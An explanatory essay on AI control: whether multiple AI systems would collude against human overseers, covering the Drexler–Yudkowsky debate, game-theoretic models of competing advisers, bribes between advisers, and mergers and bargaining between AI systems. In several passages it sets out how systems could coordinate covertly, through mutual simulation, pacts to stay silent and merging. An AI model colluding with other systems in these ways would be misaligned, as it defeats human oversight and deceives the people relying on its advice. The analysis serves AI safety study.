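Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, thinks that the systems would overcome these doubts. In the 2022 exchange on LessWrong, he asked Drexler to imagine twenty entities much smarter than people. If all twenty could do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thought it hubris for people to expect to make them choose betrayal. People might create a situation that they believed made cooperation impossible, but the systems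 would have every reason to look for a way to cooperate anyway.

He suggested they might find one through simulation. Each system could simulate a range of the systems it might be facing, estimate how likely they were to cooperate, and cooperate itself if the estimate was high enough. In the grid example, each inspector would estimate whether the others were more than 96.4% reliable. The systems wouldn't need to exchange messages, so limiting their communication channels wouldn't stop them.

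People would be left out, because they can't model such systems well enough to join the arrangement. If people could model them that well, Yudkowsky added, they wouldn't need an elaborate set of rival AIs, because they could negotiate with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate.

Whether very intelligent systems could collude depends largely on whether they would find one another predictable. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) argues that they would, because some action is best for any given situation and goal, so systems that get better at finding it will reason more and more alike. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. But if the government had kept the inspectors different, they wouldn't be in the same situation or have the same goal. Two excellent poker players may reason alike, yet neither can easily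 tell what the other will do, because neither can see the other's cards. Unlike poker players, would-be conspirators want their partners to read them correctly, but a traitor would also try to look like a partner.

Drexler anticipated part of this objection in 2019. He argued that a system clever enough to infer that others like it exist could also infer that there are systems unlike it, including judges and competitors that gain from exposing it. It would then conclude that collusion was risky or infeasible. That conclusion seems reasonable for an inspector among diverse rivals, but not for one that correctly inferred that most of the others were its copies.

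Yudkowsky also objected that Drexler's approach would teach AI systems to think about deception and about other minds, since they would have to do both to detect deception. He would rather build one system that thought only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that went off if it began to think about minds. He didn't expect that to go well either, but he thought it less dangerous than having AI systems monitor one another.

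### Two agents and a cookie

The disagreement predates the 2022 exchange. In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano quoted Yudkowsky's advice that anyone who can't accomplish a goal safely with one AI shouldn't imagine they can with two or more. Christiano disagreed, but he took the possibility of collusion seriously and illustrated it with a small game.

Every day, two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. The other agent can stop the theft, in which case it gets 1 and the thief loses 2. Since each agent gains by stopping the other, it seems that no cookie will ever be stolen.

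However, each agent could commit to stopping the other only if the other stops it, and both would then steal every day. If the designer prevents such commitments, the agents can reach the same result through repetition, because an agent that stops a theft gains 1 today and then loses 1 on every later day when the other retaliates. The designer could let them meet only once, but they might still collude by reading each other's reasoning. If the designer prevents that too, one might simulate the other. Christiano wasn't sure that these were the only routes to collusion, which is a good reason to worry about any scheme that blocks the known routes one at a time.

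But he was not convinced that the agents would look for these routes, because that depends on how developers train them. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, finds which small changes to the system would have improved its score on a given case, then makes them. Stopping a theft improves the score on the current case, and the method ignores any later retaliation, so training pushes each agent towards stopping thefts. Christiano cites a theorem that, for a simplified (convex) class of problems, a system trained this way does nearly as well over many rounds as any fixed alternative would have done on the same cases. One such alternative is an agent that always stops thefts, so an agent that kept letting them pass would fall further behind than the theorem allows.

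This protection holds only if developers score each action separately. If they scored a whole month of play, an agent that kept a truce could outscore one that started a feud, and training would favour the truce. Developers who train agents on long projects often score the finished work, so Christiano's argument covers less of current practice than it did in 2015. He limited it to the training methods of the time and to systems that pursue long-term results only through human judgements.

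### Drexler's reply

Drexler thought that Yudkowsky assumed too much by speaking of twenty "entities". He regards intelligence as a property of a system, such as skill at prediction or problem-solving, rather than as a kind of mind. A system can have this property without having long-term aims. His example in 2022 was LLMs, which developers had trained mainly to predict text. An LLM, like a novelist, can write the part of a schemer without sharing the schemer's goals.

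Drexler had also argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that any level of intelligence can serve more or less any goal, including small ones. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and making it more intelligent wouldn't by itself give it another. For a task with a narrow scope and a short deadline, gathering power would waste resources, and developers can train systems not to waste them. If the grid inspectors' only goal is to find faults in the current program, a conspiracy that would take ten years to produce any benefit wouldn't help them achieve it.

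Drexler's reply seems right for translation. It is less certain for today's agents, which plan and act over much longer tasks and whose aims a developer can't directly observe. His reply is therefore best taken as advice to keep tasks bounded, rather than a guarantee that the systems will have bounded aims.

Drexler also complained that people were dismissing promising approaches to safety on weak grounds. He said that dismissing them required "something like a theorem, not handwaving about generic 'smart entities'". His opponents claimed that every arrangement of AI systems would fail to prevent collusion. He claimed only that some arrangements would resist it, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him.

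Yudkowsky replied that nobody was going to produce a formal proof. He agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligent systems would contain a defector, since almost any coherent mind is possible, but he doubted that people could build such a set by training huge neural networks they don't understand. So he and Drexler both accept that a group that won't collude is possible, but they disagree about whether anyone could build one in time. Drexler hasn't proved his side either, because he lists conditions that tend to disrupt collusion without showing that any combination of them would hold against systems much more capable than their designers.

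Yudkowsky was also willing to accept that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but he asked how people would use them to stop somebody else's stronger systems from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that systems Yudkowsky called weak could still excel at engineering design, planning and mock attacks on proposed defences. People could use them to build those defences first, with far more resources than a later attacker would have. His answer assumes that the people with the well-organised systems get a head start, and that defence isn't much harder than attack.

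### Why different aims don't make enemies

Some readers thought that Yudkowsky's twenty systems would fight one another. One argued that two AI systems with unrelated long-term aims would almost certainly conflict, because each would want to reshape the same universe. He called this a zero-sum game and concluded that any alliance would be temporary.

In a constant-sum game, such as a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so two players have completely opposed interests and no reason to collude. But another reader showed that two AI systems wouldn't have completely opposed interests if people could switch them off. The table compares two systems that merely have different aims with two whose aims are exactly opposite, and lists A's payoff first.

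| Outcome | Different aims | Opposite aims |
|---|---|---|
| A takes control | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| B takes control | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| People switch off both | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A and B remove people, then toss a coin for control | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

When the two systems have different aims, their payoffs add up to 1 if either takes control and to 0 if people switch both off, so the game isn't constant-sum. Both systems prefer the coin toss to being switched off. A would accept even a 1% chance of control, because B's victory is no worse for A than being switched off. When their aims are opposite, B's victory is so bad for A that the coin toss is worth no more to A than being switched off, so A has no reason to join B against people.

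Even without people, the two systems would usually have something to bargain over. If fighting would destroy 20 of 100 units of resources, each system can expect 40 from an even fight and 50 from an even split. The reader who had called the game zero-sum thought such losses would be trivial beside the resources of a galaxy, and that one system would eventually be strong enough to remove the other at little loss to itself. That may be true, but a temporary alliance could still harm people.

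He made a better point about who would ally with whom. If people are one more player with aims of their own, A could join them against B as easily as it could join B against them. The table doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that A and B could both gain from an alliance, not that each is the other's best available partner.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* offers a reason to expect the AI systems to side with each other over humans. In its analogy, two rival industrial nations want to colonise a tribe, which secretly offers to help one of them against the other. But the nations meet each other many times between their meetings with the tribe. Each works out what the tribe is doing, and the rival makes a better counter-offer. They end up dividing the territory, although they hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. According to the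 post, the strong win in such cases because they can negotiate with one another faster and in more detail than with the weak. It expects AI systems to have the same advantage over people, and perhaps to settle the division by building a joint successor, a form of merger.

The tribe couldn't stop the two nations from meeting, but people who build AI systems can decide, at least at first, which of them communicate. Drexler's limits on communication are therefore a sensible response to the story, though they don't answer Yudkowsky's suggestion that the systems could reach an understanding by simulation alone. Some of the AI systems might also care about people at least a little and form a coalition around that common interest. Several readers hoped for this, but it would require developers to have partly succeeded in giving AI systems good aims.

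A designer could also try to give two systems exactly opposite aims. Yudkowsky accepted that one of them might then have a reason to defect, but he doubted that anyone could control a neural network's aims so precisely. A reader replied that inverting a goal is mathematically easy. Reversing the sign of a score in training is easy, but the trained system may pursue something other than the score, and two systems with reversed scores may still share an interest in not being switched off.

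### Pairs and large ensembles

The researcher davidad took a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), an early draft he has since largely replaced, he proposed a system with many separate AI components and addressed whether they would collude. He found Drexler's arguments convincing, but thought that preventing collusion would take careful design and large ensembles. For two players without such constraints, he sided with Yudkowsky and expected the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems became more capable. His example was debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

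The payoffs in the grid example show why a coalition's size might matter so much. When the payoff is 10 for a successful conspiracy and 5 for reporting it, a member of a pair will keep silent if it thinks its partner is more than 50% reliable. In a coalition of twenty, it has to be more than 96.4% sure of each of the others. Raising the payoff for reporting to 9 raises these thresholds to 90% and 99.4%. Two systems might well reach 90% confidence in each other, particularly if they were copies. Reaching 99.4% confidence in nineteen independent judgements would be much harder, although nobody knows how hard it would be for a superintelligent system. Experiments with much simpler pricing agents have directly tested the effects of the number and diversity of agents.

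davidad also wanted to give AI systems roles in which collusion would achieve very little. Some search algorithms use clever guesses to decide where to look first but check every result by strict rules. An AI that supplies the guesses affects how fast the algorithm runs, not whether its answer is correct. If the government wanted proof that its grid software could never open every circuit breaker at once, AI systems could suggest ways to prove it and a simple program could check each step. Even if all the AI systems colluded, they could delay the proof but couldn't get a false one accepted. This works for any requirement that people can state precisely enough for a program to check, which covers circuit breakers but probably not whether an energy policy is fair.

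## A theorem on what a user gains from competing misaligned AI systems

Drexler and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI systems would collude, but not about how much people would gain if the systems stayed rivals. Several misaligned rivals, whose aims differ from the user's, could each mislead her in their own way. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that she can still do about as well with them as with one perfectly aligned system, but only if their aims differ in the right way.

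The paper's example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. To put numbers on this, suppose there are two drugs, Alpha and Beta, and each patient needs one or the other. The doctor knows that 60% of patients need Alpha, but not which ones. She has two AI advisers, one sponsored by the maker of each drug, and both know which drug each patient needs. The doctor gets a payoff of 10 when a patient receives the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each adviser gets the same payoff as the doctor, plus 20 whenever she prescribes its sponsor's drug.

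| | Needs Alpha, gets Alpha | Needs Alpha, gets Beta | Needs Beta, gets Alpha | Needs Beta, gets Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Alpha's adviser | 30 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Beta's adviser | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Average of the advisers | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Alpha's adviser favors Alpha even for patients who need Beta, and Beta's adviser has the opposite bias. The doctor would be unwise to rely on either alone.

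### How the game works

The model extends Bayesian persuasion, a framework from economics in which an informed party commits in advance to a policy for reporting what it learns. The recipient knows this policy and correctly accounts for it when interpreting the reports.

In the version by Collina and colleagues, each adviser commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how it will respond to anything the user might say. A company does roughly this when it trains and releases a model. The user sees all the rules, decides how to question each adviser, talks to them separately and then acts. An adviser's payoff depends only on what the user does and on the facts. The theorems describe Nash equilibria, in which no adviser could do better by changing its own rule while the others kept theirs.

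An adviser that commits to a rule needn't be honest. Suppose that of every 100 patients, 60 need Alpha and 40 need Beta. Alpha's adviser says nothing, and Beta's adviser recommends Beta for all 40 who need it and for 40 of the 60 who need Alpha. Half of these recommendations are right, so when the doctor gets one, either drug is equally likely to be correct. If she follows the recommendations and prescribes Alpha to the other 20 patients, she treats 60 in 100 correctly, no more than if she had prescribed Alpha to everyone.

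### The convex-hull condition

In the table, the advisers' average payoff is always 10 more than the doctor's. Adding a constant doesn't change which drug is better, so the average reflects the doctor's preferences, although neither adviser's payoff does on its own.

The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities comes close to the user's. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*) be adviser *i*'s. There must be weights *wᵢ*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every set of facts

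|Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*.

The convex hull of a set of points is every point you can get by averaging them in this way. The hull of three points is a triangle, and the user can be in the middle, far from every corner. In the drug example, the weights are ½ and ½, *c* is −10, and the error *ε* is 0. Nobody has to know the weights, because only the proof uses them.

Extra advisers with the same bias don't break the condition, since their weights can be zero. It would still hold if Alpha's maker sponsored 99 advisers and Beta's maker sponsored one. However, advisers can differ widely without meeting it. If three advisers got bonuses of 5, 20 and 60 for Alpha, every weighted average of the bonuses would favour Alpha by at least 5. Drexler recommended diverse systems, some with opposed aims, and the theorem shows why the opposition matters.

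The condition might also hold because developers try to give their systems the user's aims and make random errors. With 10 possible actions, 10 possible states of the facts, and utilities between 0 and 1, a formula from Collina and colleagues gives 415 systems as enough for a 95% chance of an error below 0.1. With a million combinations of action and facts instead of a hundred, the number only about doubles, to 876. But the formula assumes that the systems' errors are independent. If developers all made the same errors because they relied on the same data, averaging would not remove them.

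### Why competition brings out the truth

The drug example shows how the main proof works. These are the average payoffs per patient.

| | Doctor | Alpha's adviser | Beta's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both advisers stay silent | 6 | 26 | 6 |
| Beta's adviser slants its advice, the other is silent | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| At least one adviser tells the whole truth | 10 | 22 | 18 |

If both advisers are silent, the doctor prescribes Alpha to everyone. Beta's adviser then gets 6 but could get 18 by telling the truth, so silence isn't an equilibrium. If Beta's adviser slants its advice, Alpha's adviser gets 10 but could get 22 by telling the truth, so that isn't an equilibrium either.

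No other way of misleading the doctor would last. The advisers' payoffs add up to 40 when she knows the truth and to less than 40 whenever her own payoff is below 10. At least one adviser must then be getting less than it would if she knew the truth, and that adviser can reveal the truth on its own.

The general theorem assumes that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best action, so the truth has the same effect whichever adviser tells it. If the convex-hull condition also holds, in every equilibrium the user gets at least what she would get from the perfectly aligned adviser, minus 2*ε*. The error counts twice because the weighted average can differ from her utility both in the equilibrium and after an adviser switches to telling the truth.

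The advisers also have to take one another into account. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose utilities add up to her own. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer argues for acquitting every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge then gets a utility of 5/3 out of a possible 2, the same as if she convicted everyone.

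### Fallible users and users who choose one adviser

A real user may learn only roughly how good each option is. This weakens the proof, because a small difference in what two advisers teach her could lead her to choose a different action. Collina and colleagues therefore prove another theorem for a user who reports her honest estimates in every round and chooses better options more often, but not always. Small differences in her estimates then cause only small differences in her behaviour.

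This theorem also assumes that the user's information and the advisers' are substitutes, meaning that her own information helps her less once she has theirs. Under these conditions, she gets close to the best possible result in every equilibrium. She loses up to 2*ε* from the imperfect fit, something from her occasional bad choices, and something from errors in her estimates. The errors shrink as the conversation gets longer, but the bound on them is very loose. For a choice between two options, it guarantees estimates within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability only after about 120 trillion rounds. Real conversations may converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

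The most practical result concerns a user who tries out all the advisers, then uses only the one that serves her best. An adviser can then win her over by offering what a perfectly aligned system would offer. Given the convex-hull condition, she gets at least what such a system would give her, minus 2*ε*, in every equilibrium. This holds even if she can't learn exactly which action is best. If the doctor has time for only one question per patient, she does about as well as she could by asking an aligned adviser one question.

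### Experiments

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of AI systems come closer to a user's preferences than any single system does. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that told it to answer as an everyday person, and these scores stood in for the user's preferences. A hundred rewordings of the prompt produced slightly different sets of scores, which stood in for misaligned systems. The best non-negative mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single system. When the target was people's average film ratings, the reduction was about 75%. The improvement on films depended on how the systems were weighted, since a simple average of all of them did worse than the best single one.

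A third test compared the answers of nine LLMs with those of individual Americans in opinion surveys. The best mixture again beat the best single model.

These results support the idea behind the condition more than the condition itself. Squared error averages over many cases, but *ε* limits the largest gap, so a mixture could fit 999 scenarios well and fail badly on the one that matters to the user. Also, the systems in the first two tests were one model given different wordings of the same prompt, not products of competing companies.

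The researchers then simulated the game in which the user picks one adviser, using three small tables of preferences with five or six advisers each. Each adviser started with the policy it would choose if it were the only one, and the advisers then took turns changing their policies to their own advantage. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually better. Adding a second adviser brought a large gain in most cases. According to the conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition didn't always help when the condition failed. The simulated advisers were optimising programs, not LLMs, and each changed its policy alone, so they had no opportunity to collude.

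### Advisers with a shared bias

Suppose Alpha's maker sponsors both of the doctor's advisers. Each adviser gets 26 per patient if the doctor knows nothing and 22 if she knows the truth, so neither has any reason to speak. Both stay silent without needing an agreement, and the doctor gets 6.

It is also an equilibrium for both advisers to be honest, since neither could hide what the other revealed. But both advisers prefer silence, and the doctor isn't guaranteed the better outcome.

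The doctor might do better by committing to a policy of her own. She could announce that she will prescribe Beta to everyone unless an adviser tells her which patients need which drug. If both advisers then stayed silent, each would get 4 instead of 26, so both would prefer to tell the truth. The threat works only if they believe it, and they might not, because carrying it out would leave her with 4 instead of 6.

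*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which two sellers each want a sale and know only the quality of their own product, and the buyer can also buy nothing. If the buyer does whatever looks best at the time, honesty by both sellers is an equilibrium only if her prior beliefs meet certain conditions. By committing to a suitable policy first, she can make honesty an equilibrium whatever her prior beliefs, and get the highest payoff available to her.

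### What the user has to know

The theorems assume that the user knows how each adviser behaves and draws exactly the right conclusions from what it tells her. They also assume that the advisers find an equilibrium in a complicated game. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic.

When the user is less discerning, competition may reward persuasion instead of truth. El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that optimising LLMs to win over audiences, such as customers and voters, could make the models less aligned even under instructions to stay truthful. A doctor who can count recoveries is fairly well placed to judge her advisers, unlike a minister whose policy won't show results for ten years.

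The result also assumes that the advisers commit to how they will report before they see each patient. If they could decide afterwards, Alpha's adviser would always want the doctor to prescribe Alpha, and Beta's adviser would always want Beta, so she would learn nothing from their unsupported word and would be back to 6. Evidence she could check, such as a test result, would still help. Collina and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that today's models have fixed weights and remember little between sessions, but they expect it to fit less well as AI agents become more changeable.

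### Different information and several users

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) allow the advisers to know different things. The guarantee then covers only information that all the relevant advisers share. If only Alpha's maker knows about a side effect, Beta's adviser can't reveal it.

The follow-up also adds more users, which gives advisers a new reason to stay silent. Suppose adviser A gets 1 if Ann makes the right choice and 2 if Ben, for lack of information, makes no choice. Adviser B gets 1 if Ben makes the right choice and 2 if Ann makes no choice. If each adviser must treat all users alike, A can't inform Ann without informing Ben. Informing both would give A 1 instead of 2, so it says nothing, and B does the same.

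If the advisers can treat users differently, A can inform only Ann and B can inform only Ben. A's payoff comes first in each box.

| | B stays silent | B informs Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A informs Ann | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The advisers face a prisoner's dilemma, so both speak and both users learn what they need. Collina and colleagues prove that, under a many-user version of the convex-hull condition, every user of such personalised systems does nearly as well as she would with an aligned system that had only the shared information. They compare this to a 1988 economics result in which firms that can charge each customer a different price face a prisoner's dilemma and drive prices down to cost.

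### An agreement to stay silent

If Ann's and Ben's advisers agreed to stay silent, each adviser would get 2 instead of 1, and neither user would learn anything. The convex-hull condition would still hold, but the theorem would no longer protect the users, because a Nash equilibrium rules out only changes that one adviser can make alone. Collina and colleagues don't analyse agreements among advisers.

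With a single user and an exact fit, a pact is harder to arrange. In the original drug example, Alpha's adviser would gain 4 from silence instead of the truth, but Beta's adviser would lose 12, so Alpha's adviser couldn't compensate the other for its loss. Even if one owner controlled both advisers and wanted the highest total payoff, it would have them tell the doctor the truth, because their two biases would cancel out.

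Unequal stakes change this. Suppose Alpha's adviser gets a bonus of 60 instead of 20. The condition still holds exactly, with weights of ¼ for Alpha's adviser and ¾ for Beta's. Without a pact, the doctor still learns the truth.

| | Doctor | Alpha's adviser | Beta's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Silence | 6 | 66 | 6 |
| Silence, and Alpha's adviser pays 15 | 6 | 51 | 21 |

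Both advisers now prefer that Beta's adviser be paid to stay silent rather than tell the truth, so the doctor loses everything she had gained from competition. Adding more advisers with Alpha's bias wouldn't help her, because Beta's adviser would still be the only one that needed to be paid.

Earlier work in economics does consider collusion among advisers. According to *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), someone who consults several advisers at the same time can get good advice even if they share a bias, because no single adviser can mislead her. But if the advisers can talk beforehand, they can coordinate their reports. Asking them one after another doesn't prevent this if they share a bias, since each can agree to repeat a false report as long as the earlier advisers did.

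In the drug example, an agreement to stay silent would not be enough, because Beta's adviser could take the 15, tell the doctor the truth anyway and gain another 12. Alpha's maker would need some way to enforce the agreement, or could buy Beta's adviser outright. An owner of both advisers would get a total of 72 from silence and 64 from the truth, and the doctor would have no rival adviser left to ask.

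## Why self-interested AI systems might merge

A bribe between two AI advisers works only if something enforces it. A merger removes the need for enforcement, because it leaves no separate party to break the agreement. Some writers expect capable AI systems to merge for roughly this reason, even if each cares only about its own aims.

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom supports it partly by pointing to the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He thinks better surveillance and reliable lie detection might advance the trend, while cryptography might slow it by making central control harder. But we can't tell from history where the trend will stop. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, largely because empires broke up. The argument that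 AI systems would merge doesn't depend on this trend, because it is based on what each system would gain.

### Trading or merging

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AI systems to two corporations that want to cooperate. If the corporations trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because managers and employees of a large firm often serve their own interests instead of the firm's.

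Dai thought that AI systems could avoid both kinds of cost. They could build a third system to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome by how much a system wants it. They would give the new system all their information and assets. It would have no employees with aims of their own, and the original systems would have to check it only once, while building it. Dai expected this to be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

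Scott Alexander called such a merger a "values handshake" in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. The essay, published on April Fools' Day, playfully argues for the existence of God, but the handshake doesn't depend on the rest of the argument. In his example, people build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. If both AIs agree that the first would win a war with 60% probability, they can replace themselves with one system whose goal is a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks instead of fighting.

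Two AIs could divide the universe by treaty, but Alexander thought a merged system would use resources better. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants thumbtacks, and there are two regions with 50 units of material each. A unit from the north makes three paperclips or one thumbtack, and a unit from the south makes one paperclip or three thumbtacks. If the AIs split each region equally, they make 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. A merged system that cared equally about both would make 150 of each. The two AIs could get the same result by trading, but they would have to agree on terms and trust each other to deliver. A merged system would also present a united front to any third party.

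Mergers might stop before they produced a singleton. Dai considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to share one utility function, with a trusted third party checking that they all do. Once only two blocs remained, no third party would be left to check. One reader of Alexander's essay similarly suggested that two superintelligences might do a handshake only with each other.

### What a fight would cost

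The case for merging is stronger when the alternative is a fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, asks why rational states ever go to war, since both could avoid the losses of fighting by settling beforehand.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, want the same resources, worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 whatever the outcome. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. That range is 0.2 wide because fighting would destroy 0.2 in total.

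There is always a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting if fighting destroys or uses up resources, the prize can be divided, and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. An indivisible prize may not prevent a settlement, because the parties can draw lots for it. Fearon mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

So rational opponents need a special reason to fight, and Fearon found two he considered convincing. One is that each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, it won't accept less than 0.7. If B thinks it would win with probability 0.6, it won't accept less than 0.5. Together they want 1.2, but there is only 1 to divide. They could compare what they know, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength, so neither can take the other's word.

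AI systems that could inspect each other might settle such disagreements more easily than states can. But some strengths disappear once a rival knows about them. If A proves that it can break into B's computers by showing how, B will repair the flaw.

### When one system is growing stronger

Fearon's other reason is that a side may be unable to commit itself to keeping a deal. Suppose A and B haven't yet divided the resources, and a new data centre will soon raise A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. Once it opens, A can expect 0.8 from a fight and won't accept less, so B can get at most 0.2. B can expect 0.3 from fighting now, so it attacks.

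A gets 0.5 on average and B gets 0.3, when a lasting agreement could have given them 0.6 and 0.4. A would gladly promise B its 0.4, but B knows that A would have no reason to keep the promise once the data centre opened. They therefore fail to agree even though neither has misjudged the other's strength or motives.

In this example, no credible offer can stop B from attacking if A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 0.2, the two sides' combined loss from fighting. If the rise is smaller, the outcome depends on how much B expects A to demand later.

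A may be able to buy peace if there is something to divide in the meantime. Fearon studied a longer game in which the two sides divide a new prize in every period and A sets the terms. The most A can do is give B the whole of the first prize. If A's chance of winning rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂ after the first period, and fighting costs B *c*, B attacks when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

Here δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much B values the next period's prize relative to this one's. If the chances are again 0.6 and 0.9, and B loses an amount equal to a tenth of the value of all the prizes from then on by fighting, B attacks if δ is above 0.7. So the more patient B is, the harder it is to prevent an attack by making concessions, and an AI that doesn't age might be very patient.

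One of Fearon's examples is the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength in 1914. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it had grown stronger. Fearon thought this made Germany more willing to risk war, though he didn't think it caused the war by itself. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) found that several kinds of bargaining failure result from large, rapid shifts in power. Such shifts may be common among AI systems, since a developer can replace a model with a much stronger one overnight.

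A merger would supply the missing commitment. While A's chance of winning is still 0.6, A and B could build a system, C, that will devote 60% of the resources to A's aims and 40% to B's, and give it everything they have, including the unfinished data centre. When the data centre opens, it strengthens C, and A no longer exists as a separate system that could demand more. However, A and B must complete the handover before the balance of power shifts.

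Rivals could also solve the problem without merging. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, because this removes the other side's reason to attack. European powers did something like this when they let their rivals make compensating gains. A could likewise give B part of the new data centre.

A large advantage for whoever attacks first creates a similar problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, but only 0.45 if B did. A needs at least 0.65 to keep the peace and B needs at least 0.45, which again adds up to more than 1. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated interaction doesn't help, because the victim can't retaliate. An AI that could disable its rival with one cyberattack would be in much the same position.

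### Combining two sets of aims

The usual recipe for a merged system's aims comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 proved a theorem about groups. Suppose that each member ranks risky choices by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs. For two AI systems, with a constant left out, this gives

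*U* = *wU*_A + (1 − *w*)*U*_B,

where *w* is the weight on A's aims.

Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between agents with different values, argues that partners must all maximise the same weighted sum of their values to get the full gains from trade. For example, suppose one factory would give up two paperclips to make one more thumbtack, while another would give up two thumbtacks to make one more paperclip. If the first instead makes two more paperclips and one fewer thumbtack, and the second makes two more thumbtacks and one fewer paperclip, together they gain one of each.

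The weight a merged system gives an AI's goal can differ from the share of resources that goal receives. Suppose a unit of material makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and each AI values every extra unit of its own item equally. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a paperclip adds 0.6 to the merged system's utility and a thumbtack adds 0.4, so the system makes only paperclips. Alexander's 60–40 mix needs a further assumption, such as that each AI's utility rises with the logarithm of its share, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. The same weights then produce a 60–40 split.

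In a later post, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai found a case where a weighted sum fails. One AI's goal is to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, the other's is to turn at least 60% into staples, and a smaller share is worth nothing to either. They can't both succeed, and both would fail if they split the universe equally or ruined it in a war. Suppose a merged system could achieve either the paperclip goal with probability 0.99 or the staple goal with probability 0.98. With equal weights, it would always choose paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge.

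Both AIs might accept a coin toss, since each would then have nearly an even chance of success. But a system that maximises a weighted sum never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. Dai concluded that rational AIs might agree to merge only into a system that is irrational under standard decision theory. The AIs might avoid this by tossing the coin while they build the new system and giving it only the winner's goal, provided the loser can't back out.

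It's also unclear what today's AI systems would average, since LLMs have no explicit utility function. Dai has argued that AI systems could still negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise. They would then have to judge whether the successor held those values, which is the same problem people already face with AI.

### When the systems disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's recipe also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Dai's second example shows what can go wrong when they don't. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each try at the combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

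If they stay separate, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from a try, so it goes ahead. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 from a try, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

They can do better by letting the weights depend on what happens. Suppose A is 90% sure that an asteroid contains metal, B is 90% sure that it doesn't, and they have 100 units of other resources to divide. An equal split would give each 50. If they instead agree that whichever is right will get 90 units and the other will get 10, each expects 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82 units, so both prefer this to the equal split.

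The researcher Andrew Critch worked out the general rule in 2017. An efficient merged policy multiplies each party's weight by the probability it had assigned to what then happened. If the asteroid does contain metal, A's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and B's by 0.1, so equal weights become 9 to 1. With the logarithmic utilities described above, this gives the 90–10 split.

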